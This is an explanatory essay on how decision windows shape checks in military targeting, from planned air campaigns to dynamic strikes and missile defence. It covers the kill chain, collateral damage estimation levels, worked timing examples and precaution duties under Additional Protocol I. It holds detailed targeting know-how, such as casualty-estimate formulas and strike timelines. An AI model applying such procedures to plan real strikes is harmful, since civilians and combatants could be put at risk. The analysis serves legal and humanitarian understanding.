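# Time pressure and feasible checks in military targeting, from planned strikes to missile defence

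## What kinds of engagement are there, and how much time does each allow?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon, or some other action, to it. Between the choice and the weapon's arrival, they can carry out checks, which are steps that test whether the strike is lawful, correctly aimed or authorised. For example, an analyst confirms what a building is used for, a specialist estimates the damage to its surroundings, a lawyer questions the evidence, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. A staff may have months for checks on an enemy headquarters it has known about for years, while the crew of a warship under missile attack may have seconds. The time available is called the decision window, which starts when someone detects the target or threat and ends at the last moment when acting can still work.

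Armed forces classify engagements largely by how much time they have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US manual on targeting across the services, has two categories, deliberate and dynamic, which differ mainly in timing. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) adds self-defence and "combat engagement", which covers attacks outside self-defence that are too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting. Air and missile defence also belongs in the comparison, although its target is usually a weapon already in flight.

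### Deliberate targeting

Deliberate targeting means planning strikes on known targets ahead of time. *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Huntley, 2022) says this planning happens months, weeks or days before the strike. Todd Huntley is a former US Navy lawyer who advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016.

Joint targeting follows a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then study the enemy's systems, pick out sites, people or equipment, and build a file on each. Next they work out which weapon would have the desired effect and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the harm that weapon would do to nearby civilians. The commander approves a ranked list and assigns forces to it, units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results. The Joint Chiefs of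 Staff set no fixed length for the cycle and allow its phases to overlap.

This process produces several lists. The joint target list contains targets that the staff has validated, and the restricted target list contains valid targets with limits on, for example, when or how to hit them. The no-strike list contains what law or policy protects. The staff draws up a prioritised list from the valid targets. Under NATO's definition, this list amounts to a formal order to engage once the commander approves it. Boards of operations officers, intelligence analysts, planners, logisticians and lawyers review the entries during this process. If the expected collateral damage exceeds set criteria, the decision goes to the US Secretary of Defense or the President.

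Air campaigns are planned in daily cycles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions, normally covers 24 hours, and staff spend the preceding 72 to 96 hours preparing it. About five orders are therefore in progress at once: one being assessed, one being carried out and three being prepared. Staff may spend months building a file on a target and then complete the last stages of planning in three or four days.

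Some planned targets, called on-call targets, have no scheduled attack time. The staff prepares the attack and then waits. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a building that has been under surveillance for some time but becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives.

### Dynamic targeting and the kill chain

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody planned in time for the current order. It normally happens within the 24-hour execution period. Huntley describes a cell that identified targets and struck them within hours, sometimes minutes, and says dynamic targeting made up the vast majority of US targeting over the two decades to 2022.

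A strike cell or operations centre, staffed around the clock, works through six steps that soldiers call the kill chain:

1. Find: a sensor or a person detects something that might be a target.
2. Fix: staff focus more sensors on it, establish its identity and exact position, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack.
3. Track: sensors keep hold of it. If they lose it, the staff has to go back to fixing and perhaps to finding.
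4. Target: staff check the restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
5. Engage: the order goes to the crew, who confirm the target as hostile and fire.
6. Assess: staff look at the damage and decide whether to recommend another attack.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the fourth step is often the longest because so many requirements must be met in it. Staffs shorten it by working on several steps at once. An armed drone can save more time because the aircraft that finds the target also carries the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic strikes to the same general standard of intelligence as planned ones but accept that the staff may know the target in less detail. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) is the fuller US manual on the subject, but its distribution is restricted, so public knowledge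 of how cells use their time comes mostly from general doctrine and from people who served in them.

Time-sensitive targets take precedence over others. These are targets that the joint force commander has decided need an immediate response because they are fleeting or dangerous. A typical example is a mobile missile launcher that the staff knows exists but has not located. The staff therefore does much of the decision-making before anyone finds it. A sample NATO table assigns each kind of time-sensitive target a priority, an approving commander, an authorised level of collateral damage and a required source of identification in advance. Its entry for a loaded Scud launcher within range of NATO forces is to engage at once with any available weapon. The U.S. Air Force complains that people also apply the label to important targets that are unlikely to move soon, such as a higher headquarters,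 and that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike.

### Self-defence

A self-defence strike answers a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one. Huntley explains that, for US forces, self-defence is a justification rather than a separate kind of targeting, and that these strikes are dynamic strikes with notably fewer restrictions. No one gives a standard figure for the time available, but delay may kill troops who are under fire. Forces often skip the formal collateral damage estimate, though a specially trained person on the ground may make a rougher one. They must still take feasible precautions to protect civilians. To defend a partner's troops, US forces also need prior authority from the Secretary of Defense or the President, which passes down through the rules of engagement.

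The time available for checks depends on how broadly a unit interprets "hostile intent". Huntley cites a *New York Times* report in which a former officer said that a car driving miles from friendly forces could in some cases count as hostile intent. In Huntley's experience, such a car would have prompted further questions, such as whether anyone had intercepted a conversation about an attack or whether the car had just left a known bomb factory. Both accounts come from people who worked inside these operations. Under the broader interpretation, a unit could claim urgency even when it had time to ask such questions.

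### Air and missile defence

In missile defence, the incoming missile's flight time limits how long the defender has to act. NATO's *Ballistic Missile Intercept* (2016), a public diagram, allows "only minutes to react" to a ballistic missile. It shows the missile's stages burning out a quarter of the way through the flight, the interceptor launching at the halfway point, and the two meeting at three quarters. On those proportions, a ten-minute flight would leave five minutes to detect, track and evaluate the missile and decide whether to fire. The interceptor would then fly for two and a half minutes and meet the missile two and a half minutes before it was due to land. Both the flight time and the proportions vary with range.

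Ships have had less time. The crew of the US destroyer USS Carney, which faced Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, had "literal seconds" to detect an incoming missile and decide how to engage it, according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

### Who acts

All these settings involve the same jobs, but different people do them, and sometimes no one does. Intelligence analysts work towards positive identification, which is reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a lawful military one. Weaponeers choose the weapon, the quantity and the aim point, and certified analysts estimate collateral damage. The target engagement authority, often a general officer, is the commander who can approve the strike and may be able to delegate that power. The operator, whether a pilot, a drone crew or a sailor at a console, releases the weapon. Once the commander has approved the missions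 on an air tasking order, the U.S. Air Force normally passes engagement authority to the crews flying them. In a dynamic strike, the crew may instead need clearance from a controller.

A US judge advocate, or military lawyer, advises on the law and the rules of engagement but does not approve targets and has no veto. Huntley describes the job as mostly asking questions, such as how old a report is, what connects a man to the enemy, and whether another weapon would achieve the same result with less harm. These questions help only if the lawyer already knows the operation, and Huntley thinks a judge advocate who sits in an office waiting for questions has failed.

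In deliberate targeting, these specialists meet on boards, while in a strike cell most of them share a room. In a self-defence strike, the highest-ranking person on the ground may give an approval that would otherwise have to come from a general. If a lawyer is involved, they are in the operations centre that coordinates the aircraft. In missile defence, machines do much of the staff's work. In NATO's scheme, the system calculates the trajectory, evaluates the threat and determines the best option for interception.

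### Where the categories blur

Mark Odom, a retired US brigadier general who mentors army staffs in training, doubts that the division between deliberate and dynamic targeting holds up in practice. His *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* reports that in repeated exercises US divisions abandoned their deliberate plan on the day of execution and found and struck targets dynamically. The plans were perhaps never very deliberate, since a planned strike calls for search areas of one or two square kilometres at most, and the divisions drew areas of tens of square kilometres and left them unchanged through a 96-hour cycle. Odom also finds no clear line in doctrine, which leaves it uncertain how to classify a strike on a target that the staff selected in advance but that was found by a different sensor and hit by a different weapon than planned.

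Benhur Rodriguez, an army warrant officer, argues in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC* (2024) that treating targeting as purely dynamic lengthens coordination on the day, and that valuable targets escape in the meantime. Odom concedes this drawback but argues that dynamic strikes are more accurate because they go to where the enemy is, rather than where the staff expected the enemy to be.

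Neither writer gives counts, and there may be none, because according to Odom divisions do not record battle damage separately for the two processes. The observation also comes from exercises against mobile ground forces and may not apply to an air campaign against fixed buildings. Still, it is a reason not to infer the available time from whether a strike is called "deliberate" or "dynamic", since the real decisions may be made in the last hour before a deliberate strike, and a dynamic strike may hit a site that has been in a database for years.

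### Three causes of haste

A short decision window can have quite different origins.

Sometimes the target or threat determines how much time is available. For example, a force may have to act before a launcher drives off, a missile lands or a patrol takes casualties. Earlier detection can give it more time, and preparation can leave less to do in that time, but more staff or a more patient commander cannot add any.

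In other cases there are more targets than the staff can handle. Odom writes that an artillery intelligence officer can process only a limited number of targets an hour, and that most divisions can assemble only one team of analysts for round-the-clock dynamic work without outside help. The U.S. Air Force says its operations centres typically have too few staff for robust target planning and rely on support from units at home. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, one such unit developed about three quarters of the targets for the U.S. air commander. If twenty analysts each work twelve hours on a list of a thousand targets, each target gets about fourteen minutes of one analyst's time, even if the targets are fixed.

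The command can also set the tempo by choosing the length of the air tasking cycle, the opening date of a campaign and the number of targets for its first night. These choices have limits. The U.S. Air Force attributes the usual cycle to the physical demands of time and distance, and a slow campaign may give the enemy time to disperse or strike first. But the Air Force also warns that people caught up in the daily rhythm can fall into "blind target servicing", working through targets without regard to the purpose.

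The causes of time pressure overlap. A commander who orders a thousand strikes in a day sets a fast pace, which also gives analysts a large volume of targets to check. The remedy depends on which cause came first. More people or a shorter target list will relieve an overloaded staff, but if a commander ordered the fast pace, only another order will slow it.

### What someone with a doubt can do

Responses to a doubtful order or target range from full compliance to outright refusal, and most of those in between have some basis in doctrine. When staff first detect a possible target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give them options that include continuing to look, diverting the mission and cancelling it. NATO wants formal records of the advice that commanders receive, and wants an attack suspended or cancelled if the target proves not to be military or the expected civilian harm proves excessive.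 A person could make any of the responses below, and in principle an AI system could too, if it were connected to the right systems.

| Response | What happens | Does it need an answer from a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Record a concern | The doubt goes into a log or target file | No |
| Warn | The doubt reaches the crew or commander before firing | No, but it changes nothing unless someone heeds it |
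| Ask for confirmation | Someone re-examines the target or the order | Yes |
| Request more intelligence | An analyst or a sensor looks again | Usually; a system could re-aim a sensor it controls |
| Consult a lawyer | A legal adviser examines the facts | Yes |
| Refer upward | A more senior commander decides | Yes |
| Delay | The weapon stays unfired while the window runs down | No |
| Propose a less harmful option | Someone considers another weapon, aim point or hour | Yes |
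| Withhold | Whoever controls the weapon does not fire | No |
| Abort after launch | Whoever controls the weapon diverts or disables it in flight, if the design allows | No |

Not everyone can take every action on the list. A US legal adviser can question, warn and press for referral upward but cannot withhold the weapon. An AI decision-support system, which is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for the people who make the decision, is in much the same position unless its designers have let its warnings block the weapon's release. The operator can withhold the weapon but may know far less about the target than the analysts do.

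When a response needs an answer, as a request for confirmation does, its effect depends largely on what happens if no one replies. If the strike goes ahead anyway, the request was in effect a warning. If the weapon is held until someone replies, the request delays the launch, and in missile defence a long enough delay lets the incoming missile land.

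## How can one tell whether a check fits into the time available?

A check fits if the staff can complete it, along with every other step that has to happen in sequence, and the weapon can still arrive before the decision window closes. As an inequality:

S + C + F < W

A check fits if C + F + S ≤ W, where C is the time the check takes, F is the weapon's flight time, and S is the total time for the other steps that must run one after another. W is the decision window, measured here to the last moment at which the weapon's arrival would still be useful. If the other steps take eight minutes, the weapon flies for two and the window is fifteen minutes, the check can take at most five minutes.

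The time needed for checking, C, includes waiting. If a lawyer needs two minutes to review a file but is busy for the next ten, the review adds twelve minutes. Durations also vary, so a check that fits on a quiet day may not fit on a busy one.

Few figures on how long targeting takes are public. Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (2005), in *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, simulated a US air operations centre for the Air Force, using its manuals, interviews with veterans and site visits. In their model, the centre took between 8.12 and 29.40 minutes, and 19.56 on average, to process a proposed target, work out how to strike it, approve the plan and release the orders. These figures are two decades old, exclude the weapon's flight time and cover the centre's work as a whole. Public figures for individual checks are rarer still.

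### What each check needs and what it can miss

The first check is positive identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009), an early edition of the US instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage, requires staff to define the object by both function and location. They need recent imagery, intercepted signals, a witness or some other source to show how people use it and where its edges are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's later edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), has staff identify the target while building its file and again before the attack. If they cannot identify it, they stop work on the collateral damage estimate.

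Analysts can misidentify a target because a building has changed use since anyone last looked, or because they read ambiguous behaviour as what they expected to see. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feedback from operations indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. Later checks may not correct the mistake, because they assume the identification is correct. If analysts mistake a clinic for a barracks, the casualty estimate will leave out the patients.

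Checking a target against the no-strike list requires a current database with accurate coordinates. The list's most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Staff must compare every target with the latest list before an attack, including in dynamic targeting. The search itself is probably quick, because they can display the list as a layer on an electronic map. It finds only sites that someone has recorded, so a clear result does not show that an area is free of protected sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* notes that the data can be out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have the Defense Intelligence Agency look for duplicate entries, mismatched names and wrong category codes, and analysts are also supposed to search imagery for protected sites missing from the list. The Joint Chiefs of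 Staff want each protected building on a military base recorded as a separate facility, and staff must assume it still has its protected function unless someone confirms otherwise.

Observing civilian movement, or establishing the "pattern of life", requires a sensor or an informant that can keep the site under observation. It reveals regular gatherings, such as a weekly market or the end of a school day, but can miss people who stay indoors or depart from their routine. It has no standard duration, and extra staff cannot shorten it much, because finding out what happens at a site at night requires watching it at night.

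The collateral damage estimate is the most elaborate check. The analyst first draws a circle around the target or aim point, with a radius that combines the reach of the weapon's effects with its likely delivery error. If nothing protected lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst moves to the next of five levels, which requires more information and usually restricts the strike further. These details come from the 2015 edition, but a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites one dated July 2024, so current practice may differ.

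| Level | What the analyst does | What a low result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms the identification, looks for civilian uses and hazards such as toxic chemicals, and draws one radius wide enough for almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Draws a radius for precision-guided weapons in general | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | Draws a radius for a particular warhead and fuze | That weapon, or one with a smaller radius |
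| 4 | Works out how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast | A particular weapon, normally set to explode underground or inside the target |
| 5 | Estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure | A strike within the casualty limit for the operation |

The error has two parts, the weapon's distance from the aim point and the error in the target's recorded position. The analyst combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If 90 per cent of weapons land within six metres of the aim point, and the target's recorded position is within eight metres of its true position 90 per cent of the time, the combined error is ten metres. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing unprotected in the open would have less than a 10 per cent chance of serious injury. Level 4 uses damage to buildings instead, because it assumes civilians are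 indoors. Level 5 multiplies floor area by a typical population density and a casualty factor. For a hypothetical building of 10,000 square feet, with four people per thousand square feet and a casualty factor of one half, the estimate is 20 casualties.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against treating such a figure as a precise count. The method does not cover pedestrians or passing cars whose presence no one could predict, weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions, for example of stored ammunition. It also depends on recent information. If the analyst has no imagery less than 90 days old, the commander must be told of the added risk. The Joint Chiefs do not say how long an estimate takes. They intend trained analysts to be able to work quickly when necessary, but describe the study of nearby buildings at level 4 as time-consuming. A controller on the ground or an aircrew making the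 rougher "field" estimate normally skips level 4 and reports the result by voice.

Weapon choice depends on the target's construction, the effect the commander wants and the weapons within reach. A smaller warhead, a different aim point or a delayed fuze can spare people nearby. Some choices only shift the danger, since a bomb that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but more to people outdoors. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes one software package that produces precise coordinates, predicts a weapon's effects and estimates collateral damage, so staff should not have to pass the target between separate tools. Even a perfect choice of weapon does not help if the target is wrong. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, recall that US aircraft twice hit Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan with weapons that landed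 exactly where the crews had aimed them.

Legal review needs a lawyer who already knows the operation. Huntley asked staff for "specific and articulable facts" showing that a building had a military purpose or that a person belonged to the enemy. Explaining the conclusion aloud can expose a gap in the evidence. However, the lawyer relies on specialists for the facts and will probably miss an error they all share. Huntley does not say how long the legal review alone takes.

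Approval requires briefing a commander who has the authority and can be reached. The commander can stop a strike whose military value does not justify its risks, but depends on the briefing being accurate. Under the 2015 instruction, a casualty estimate above a set number sent the decision to a higher level. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed that number from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in the same article, argued that such a limit forces people to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

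Approval also has the longest published duration. David Deptula, a retired US general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that getting a target in Syria approved could take over 45 days in 2015. He blamed a rule that allowed strikes on some targets only if staff were completely certain of causing no collateral damage. He also said that a four-star general had to approve every bomb early in the war in Afghanistan.

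Deconfliction, the last check, keeps the strike away from friendly forces. Staff need the positions of troops and aircraft and the weapon's expected path. They can then spot a patrol too close to the target or an aircraft that would cross the line of fire, but they will miss a unit that has failed to report its position. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have the joint commander settle deconfliction procedures in advance.

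### A mobile launcher with a 20-minute window

Suppose a drone spots what looks like a mobile missile launcher, and analysts expect it to drive away in 20 minutes. An armed aircraft is nearby. The table compares doing every step in turn with overlapping the independent steps. The durations are invented.

| Step | Minutes needed | One after another | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and locate the launcher | 5 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
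| Search the no-strike list | 1 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Choose a weapon | 2 | 6–8 | 2–4 |
| Deconflict with friendly forces | 3 | 8–11 | 2–5 |
| Estimate collateral damage, levels 1 to 3 | 4 | 11–15 | 5–9 |
| Legal review | 3 | 15–18 | 5–8 |
| Reach and brief the commander | 5 | 18–23 | 9–14 |
| Pass the order; crew confirms the target | 2 | 23–25 | 14–16 |
| Weapon flight | 2 | 25–27 | 16–18 |

If the checks are run one after another, the strike takes 27 minutes and comes seven minutes too late. Overlapping them reduces this to 18 minutes, because two checks run side by side take only as long as the longer one. This requires enough people to work at the same time, and a rough position by minute two so that the search of the no-strike list can begin. If the identification then fails, the rest of the work is wasted, but little is lost.

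Delegation shortens the wait for approval. If the commander has already authorised someone in the room to approve strikes on launchers of this kind, approval might take two minutes instead of five, and the total falls to 15 minutes. But a more senior officer, who may know more about the wider consequences, then no longer sees the case.

Preparation can save more time. Staff could map likely launch sites the week before and estimate the damage around each, leaving one minute on the day to confirm that nothing had changed. For a moving target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts draw the danger radius around protected buildings along its likely route, which shows in advance where on the road a strike would endanger them. But cutting the damage estimate from four minutes to one shortens the total by only one minute, from 15 to 14, because everyone then waits for the three-minute legal review.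 Newman and colleagues call this moving the bottleneck. If the lawyer has followed the evidence from the start and needs only a minute at the end, the total drops to 12. Rehearsal may also help. Veterans of the 2003 invasion of Iraq told Newman and colleagues that practising the procedures was one of the two things that had most improved command and control since Afghanistan.

Several days' observation of civilian movement cannot fit, so it is the first check to drop. The drone can watch while the staff work, but 15 minutes of video shows only who is there now, not who usually arrives at noon. The next to drop is detailed study of nearby buildings, which would extend the 15-minute version to 25 minutes if it took ten. Referral to a distant headquarters also doesn't fit if an answer takes ten minutes instead of two, since the total would be 23 minutes.

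If the window were 13 minutes, the staff would have to give up more. Without estimates prepared in advance, they would probably fall back on a spoken field estimate, and the lawyer would have to raise questions while others worked. They would still have to identify the target, search the no-strike list, make a rough estimate and get a decision from someone with authority. The time left for the other steps depends on how long identification takes. If it took 12 minutes instead of five, the process would need 22 minutes even with delegated approval, and the staff would have to let the launcher go or try to follow it to its next stop.

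The average of 19.56 minutes that Newman and colleagues found would also be too slow here, because a two-minute flight brings the total to almost 22 minutes and the window is 20. The fastest run in their model would leave nearly ten minutes to spare. Whether a check fits therefore depends on how well the centre is working that day and on the window itself, which is only an estimate of when the launcher will leave.

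Under any version of the timetable, someone can still enter the target area while the weapon is in flight. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so it can be outside the crew's view when they fire and beside the launcher when the weapon lands. To avoid hitting it, the crew would have to see it coming and divert the weapon, because more checking before launch would not help.

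### A thousand targets a day

Checks on fixed targets can run out of time too, if there are many targets. Suppose a staff has to review 1,000 targets a day and each review takes 30 minutes. That is 500 hours of work a day, which requires about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for illness or days off. If each target also needs 30 minutes from a second specialist, the number of people needed doubles.

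With only ten reviewers on duty at any time, the staff can handle 480 targets a day. The other 520 join a queue, which reaches 2,600 after five days. In terms of the inequality, the time available for a target is long, but most of it is spent in the queue.

In the 2003 Iraq war, most of the targeting workload came from targets that nobody had classed as urgent. Newman and colleagues cite a US count of 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets, while staff nominated some 30,000 targets in all. However, dynamic strikes came to dominate the later campaigns that Huntley describes.

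The opening of the 2026 war with Iran was faster. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. A fresh 30-minute review of each strike would have occupied about 38 people for all 12 hours. RUSI attributes the scale to data that staff had gathered over decades, which means much of the work was done before the first day.

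Review is much easier to fit in if it starts early. Spreading the same 500 hours over 25 days reduces the work to 20 hours a day, less than one reviewer around the clock. But the oldest reviews will be more than three weeks old when the strikes begin, so someone has to check the targets again for changes. If that takes five minutes per target, a thousand targets need another 83 staff hours just before the attack. Early review helps only if the commander sets those hours aside.

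Adding reviewers is possible but slow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff qualify collateral damage analysts in a five-day course. Under the 2015 instruction, those analysts must then demonstrate their competence under supervision in their own unit before making estimates for real operations, so a command that discovers a shortage on the first night of a campaign cannot fix it that week.

### When delay is worth its cost

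That a check fits does not settle whether to do it. Delay is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs what it is likely to lose:

p × H > q × L

Here p is the chance that waiting will produce information that stops or changes a wrongful strike, and H is the harm this would avoid. The variable q is the chance that the delay will let a genuine target escape or attack, and L is the resulting loss.

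Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the launcher is a civilian lorry, and that five more minutes of observation would reveal the mistake in 60 per cent of such cases. Then p is 3 per cent. If those five minutes carry a 10 per cent chance of losing a genuine launcher, waiting makes sense only if hitting the lorry would be more than about three times as bad as losing the launcher. A commander might well judge that it is if the launcher is empty, but perhaps not if it is about to fire at a city. Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, but writing them down at least shows what people disagree about.

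For a fixed building that poses no immediate threat, q is close to zero, so even a small chance of finding an error justifies waiting another day. Whether to wait then depends almost entirely on p, and a long delay does not necessarily raise p. If the same analyst looks again at the same old photograph, p is also close to zero. Waiting helps only if new information can be obtained, someone looks for it, and the person who controls the weapon is willing to act on it.

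Waiting can also make a strike more dangerous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe collateral damage estimates as perishable, since a street that was empty during the analysis may fill up before the attack. A staff that delays therefore has to keep watching the target area, or its earlier checks lose value while it does the later ones. The Joint Chiefs also say the estimation method alone should not stop an attack on a lawful target.

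Sometimes waiting brings a better weapon rather than better information. Houston Cantwell, a retired US general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 with two F-16 fighters. The convoy came under fire from buildings in a town, and the rules allowed the pilots to respond with 500-pound bombs. They held back because the bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings and the enemy fire did not seem to be killing anyone. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. If vehicles had been exploding, waiting 15 minutes could have led to many deaths.

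Deptula gives an opposing example, in which he says restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar early in the war. He asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, because it depends on whether the strike would have succeeded and what the Taliban would have done without him. Both men are also judging with hindsight, while a commander at the time has only the estimates of p and q. A target that gets away is also usually easier to notice than a mistake that another look would have prevented.

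## What does the law require when time is short?

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, requires attackers to take precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main list. Article 57 covers precautions in attack, and Article 82 covers legal advisers. Most of these duties are worded to allow for circumstances such as a lack of time, but the proportionality rule, which bans excessive civilian harm, is not.

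| Duty | Who has it | Allowance for circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians (57(1)) | Everyone conducting military operations | None stated |
| Verify that the target is military (57(2)(a)(i)) | Those who plan or decide on the attack | "Everything feasible" |
| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm (57(2)(a)(ii)) | Those who plan or decide on the attack | "All feasible precautions" |
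| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (57(2)(a)(iii)) | Those who plan or decide on the attack | None stated |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful (57(2)(b)) | Anyone in a position to stop it | Applies once the problem "becomes apparent" |
| Give civilians effective advance warning (57(2)(c)) | The attacker | "Unless circumstances do not permit" |
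| Make legal advisers available to commanders (82) | The state | "When necessary" |

In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes that an army must verify targets using the most effective means reasonably available to it, and that a commander who bombs on mere suspicion breaks the law. The army does not have to own advanced surveillance equipment. Quéguiner adds that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information in case the target has changed.

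Some ways of reducing harm take almost no time on the day of an attack, because a commander can settle them in advance for a whole class of targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack bridges in towns from an angle that made bombs that missed more likely to fall in the river than on houses. In Iraq in 2003, US forces tried to bomb urban areas at night, when fewer people were in the streets.

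A warning must leave civilians time to act on it. A UN commission criticised Israeli forces over reports that in Lebanon in 2006 they sometimes warned people only two hours before a threatened attack. A warning can also come too early. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it might attack the Serbian television building, and attacked it on 23 April. Quéguiner writes that by then the threat no longer seemed plausible. An attacker may omit the warning if giving it would seriously compromise the operation, as it probably would if the target were a launcher that could drive away. Civilians who stay after a warning keep their legal protection.

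### Which duties bind the United States?

The United States is not among the 174 parties to Additional Protocol I, but it must still obey customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) point out in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the United States generally accepts as custom the Protocol's rules on verification, proportionality, precautions and cancelling attacks. The ICRC considers the duty to provide legal advisers customary too, and the United States does not object to it.

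The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual also instructs US forces to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the manual gives the department's personnel authoritative legal guidance but does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government. The department can revise it without any other state's consent, as it did in 2016 and 2023.

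### What "feasible" means

A precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This wording comes from a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps and from the declaration Britain made when it ratified Additional Protocol I. The US manual also uses it. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, calls it generally accepted. The declaration Britain made when it signed the Protocol mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian considerations. This seemed to let armies put their military interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations on ratification.

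Time is one of the circumstances that determine whether a check is feasible. A check that cannot be finished before the decision must be made is not practicable, so the law does not require it. Even a check that can be finished in time may not be feasible, since it might take a drone away from a more urgent task. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, recommends considering both the time needed to gather more information and the time available before the military advantage changes or the risk to friendly forces becomes immediate.

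So attackers with more time have to take more precautions. The US manual's examples of feasible precautions include looking at the target with surveillance aircraft and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. A staff with months to prepare can usually do both, but a patrol under fire may not be able to do either.

Some duties remain even when time is very short. Quéguiner accepts that when a target appears suddenly, staff will have to analyse it quickly, using criteria set beforehand, but insists that the procedure leave room for practical precautions. Quéguiner cites an investigation by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US process for assessing collateral damage usually worked well for planned targets but not for sudden ones, where the lack of time often led to disproportionate bombing.

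### Planners and those who carry out the attack

The people who plan or decide on an attack must actively look for information about the target. The crew that carries it out does not have to repeat that research, but must stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Quéguiner gives the example of an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre who find that the building displays a protective emblem, such as a red cross. They must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. They may not attack unless they receive further information confirming that the target is military, so they must hold fire if nobody replies. A crew that attacked anyway could not escape responsibility by saying it had followed orders.

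On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already struck a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. The planners suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look. After learning that the convoy contained both civilian and military vehicles, they cancelled all further strikes. Quéguiner thinks they were right to stop but could still be liable, because the doubts should have arisen before the first attack.

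The duty can continue after launch if someone can still control the weapon. In the same campaign, a pilot who had released a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods.

Proportionality is harder for a crew to judge than the identity of a target. If commanders want to stop an advancing army by destroying every bridge over a river, destroying one bridge may look pointless to the crew attacking it. Some legal commentators conclude that in such operations only those who give the orders should be criminally responsible for excessive harm. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the target bridge must at least pause to let them leave, or ask for the order to be confirmed given what has changed.

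In a dynamic strike, the same person sometimes chooses the target and fires. That person then has to fulfil both sets of duties in one decision window.

### Doubt about the target

Attackers often run out of time before they can resolve their doubts about a target. If they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. If there is doubt about whether such a place is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

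Read literally, these rules would forbid an attack if there were any doubt at all. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because it conflicts with how states have long fought. They also decline to name a fixed level of certainty, because they think it depends on the whole situation. Britain holds that the presumption applies only when doubt is substantial.

The 2016 edition of the US manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Under the July 2023 edition, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. The change was less abrupt for objects than for people because, as Voss notes, the United States had already accepted the same presumption for objects in the treaty on mines and booby traps, which it ratified in 1999.

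Commanders must decide in good faith and exercise professional judgement. The 2023 edition lists circumstances that affect how much certainty they need: the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage of the attack. A commander with five minutes can therefore lawfully act on weaker evidence than one with a week, but neither may act on speculation.

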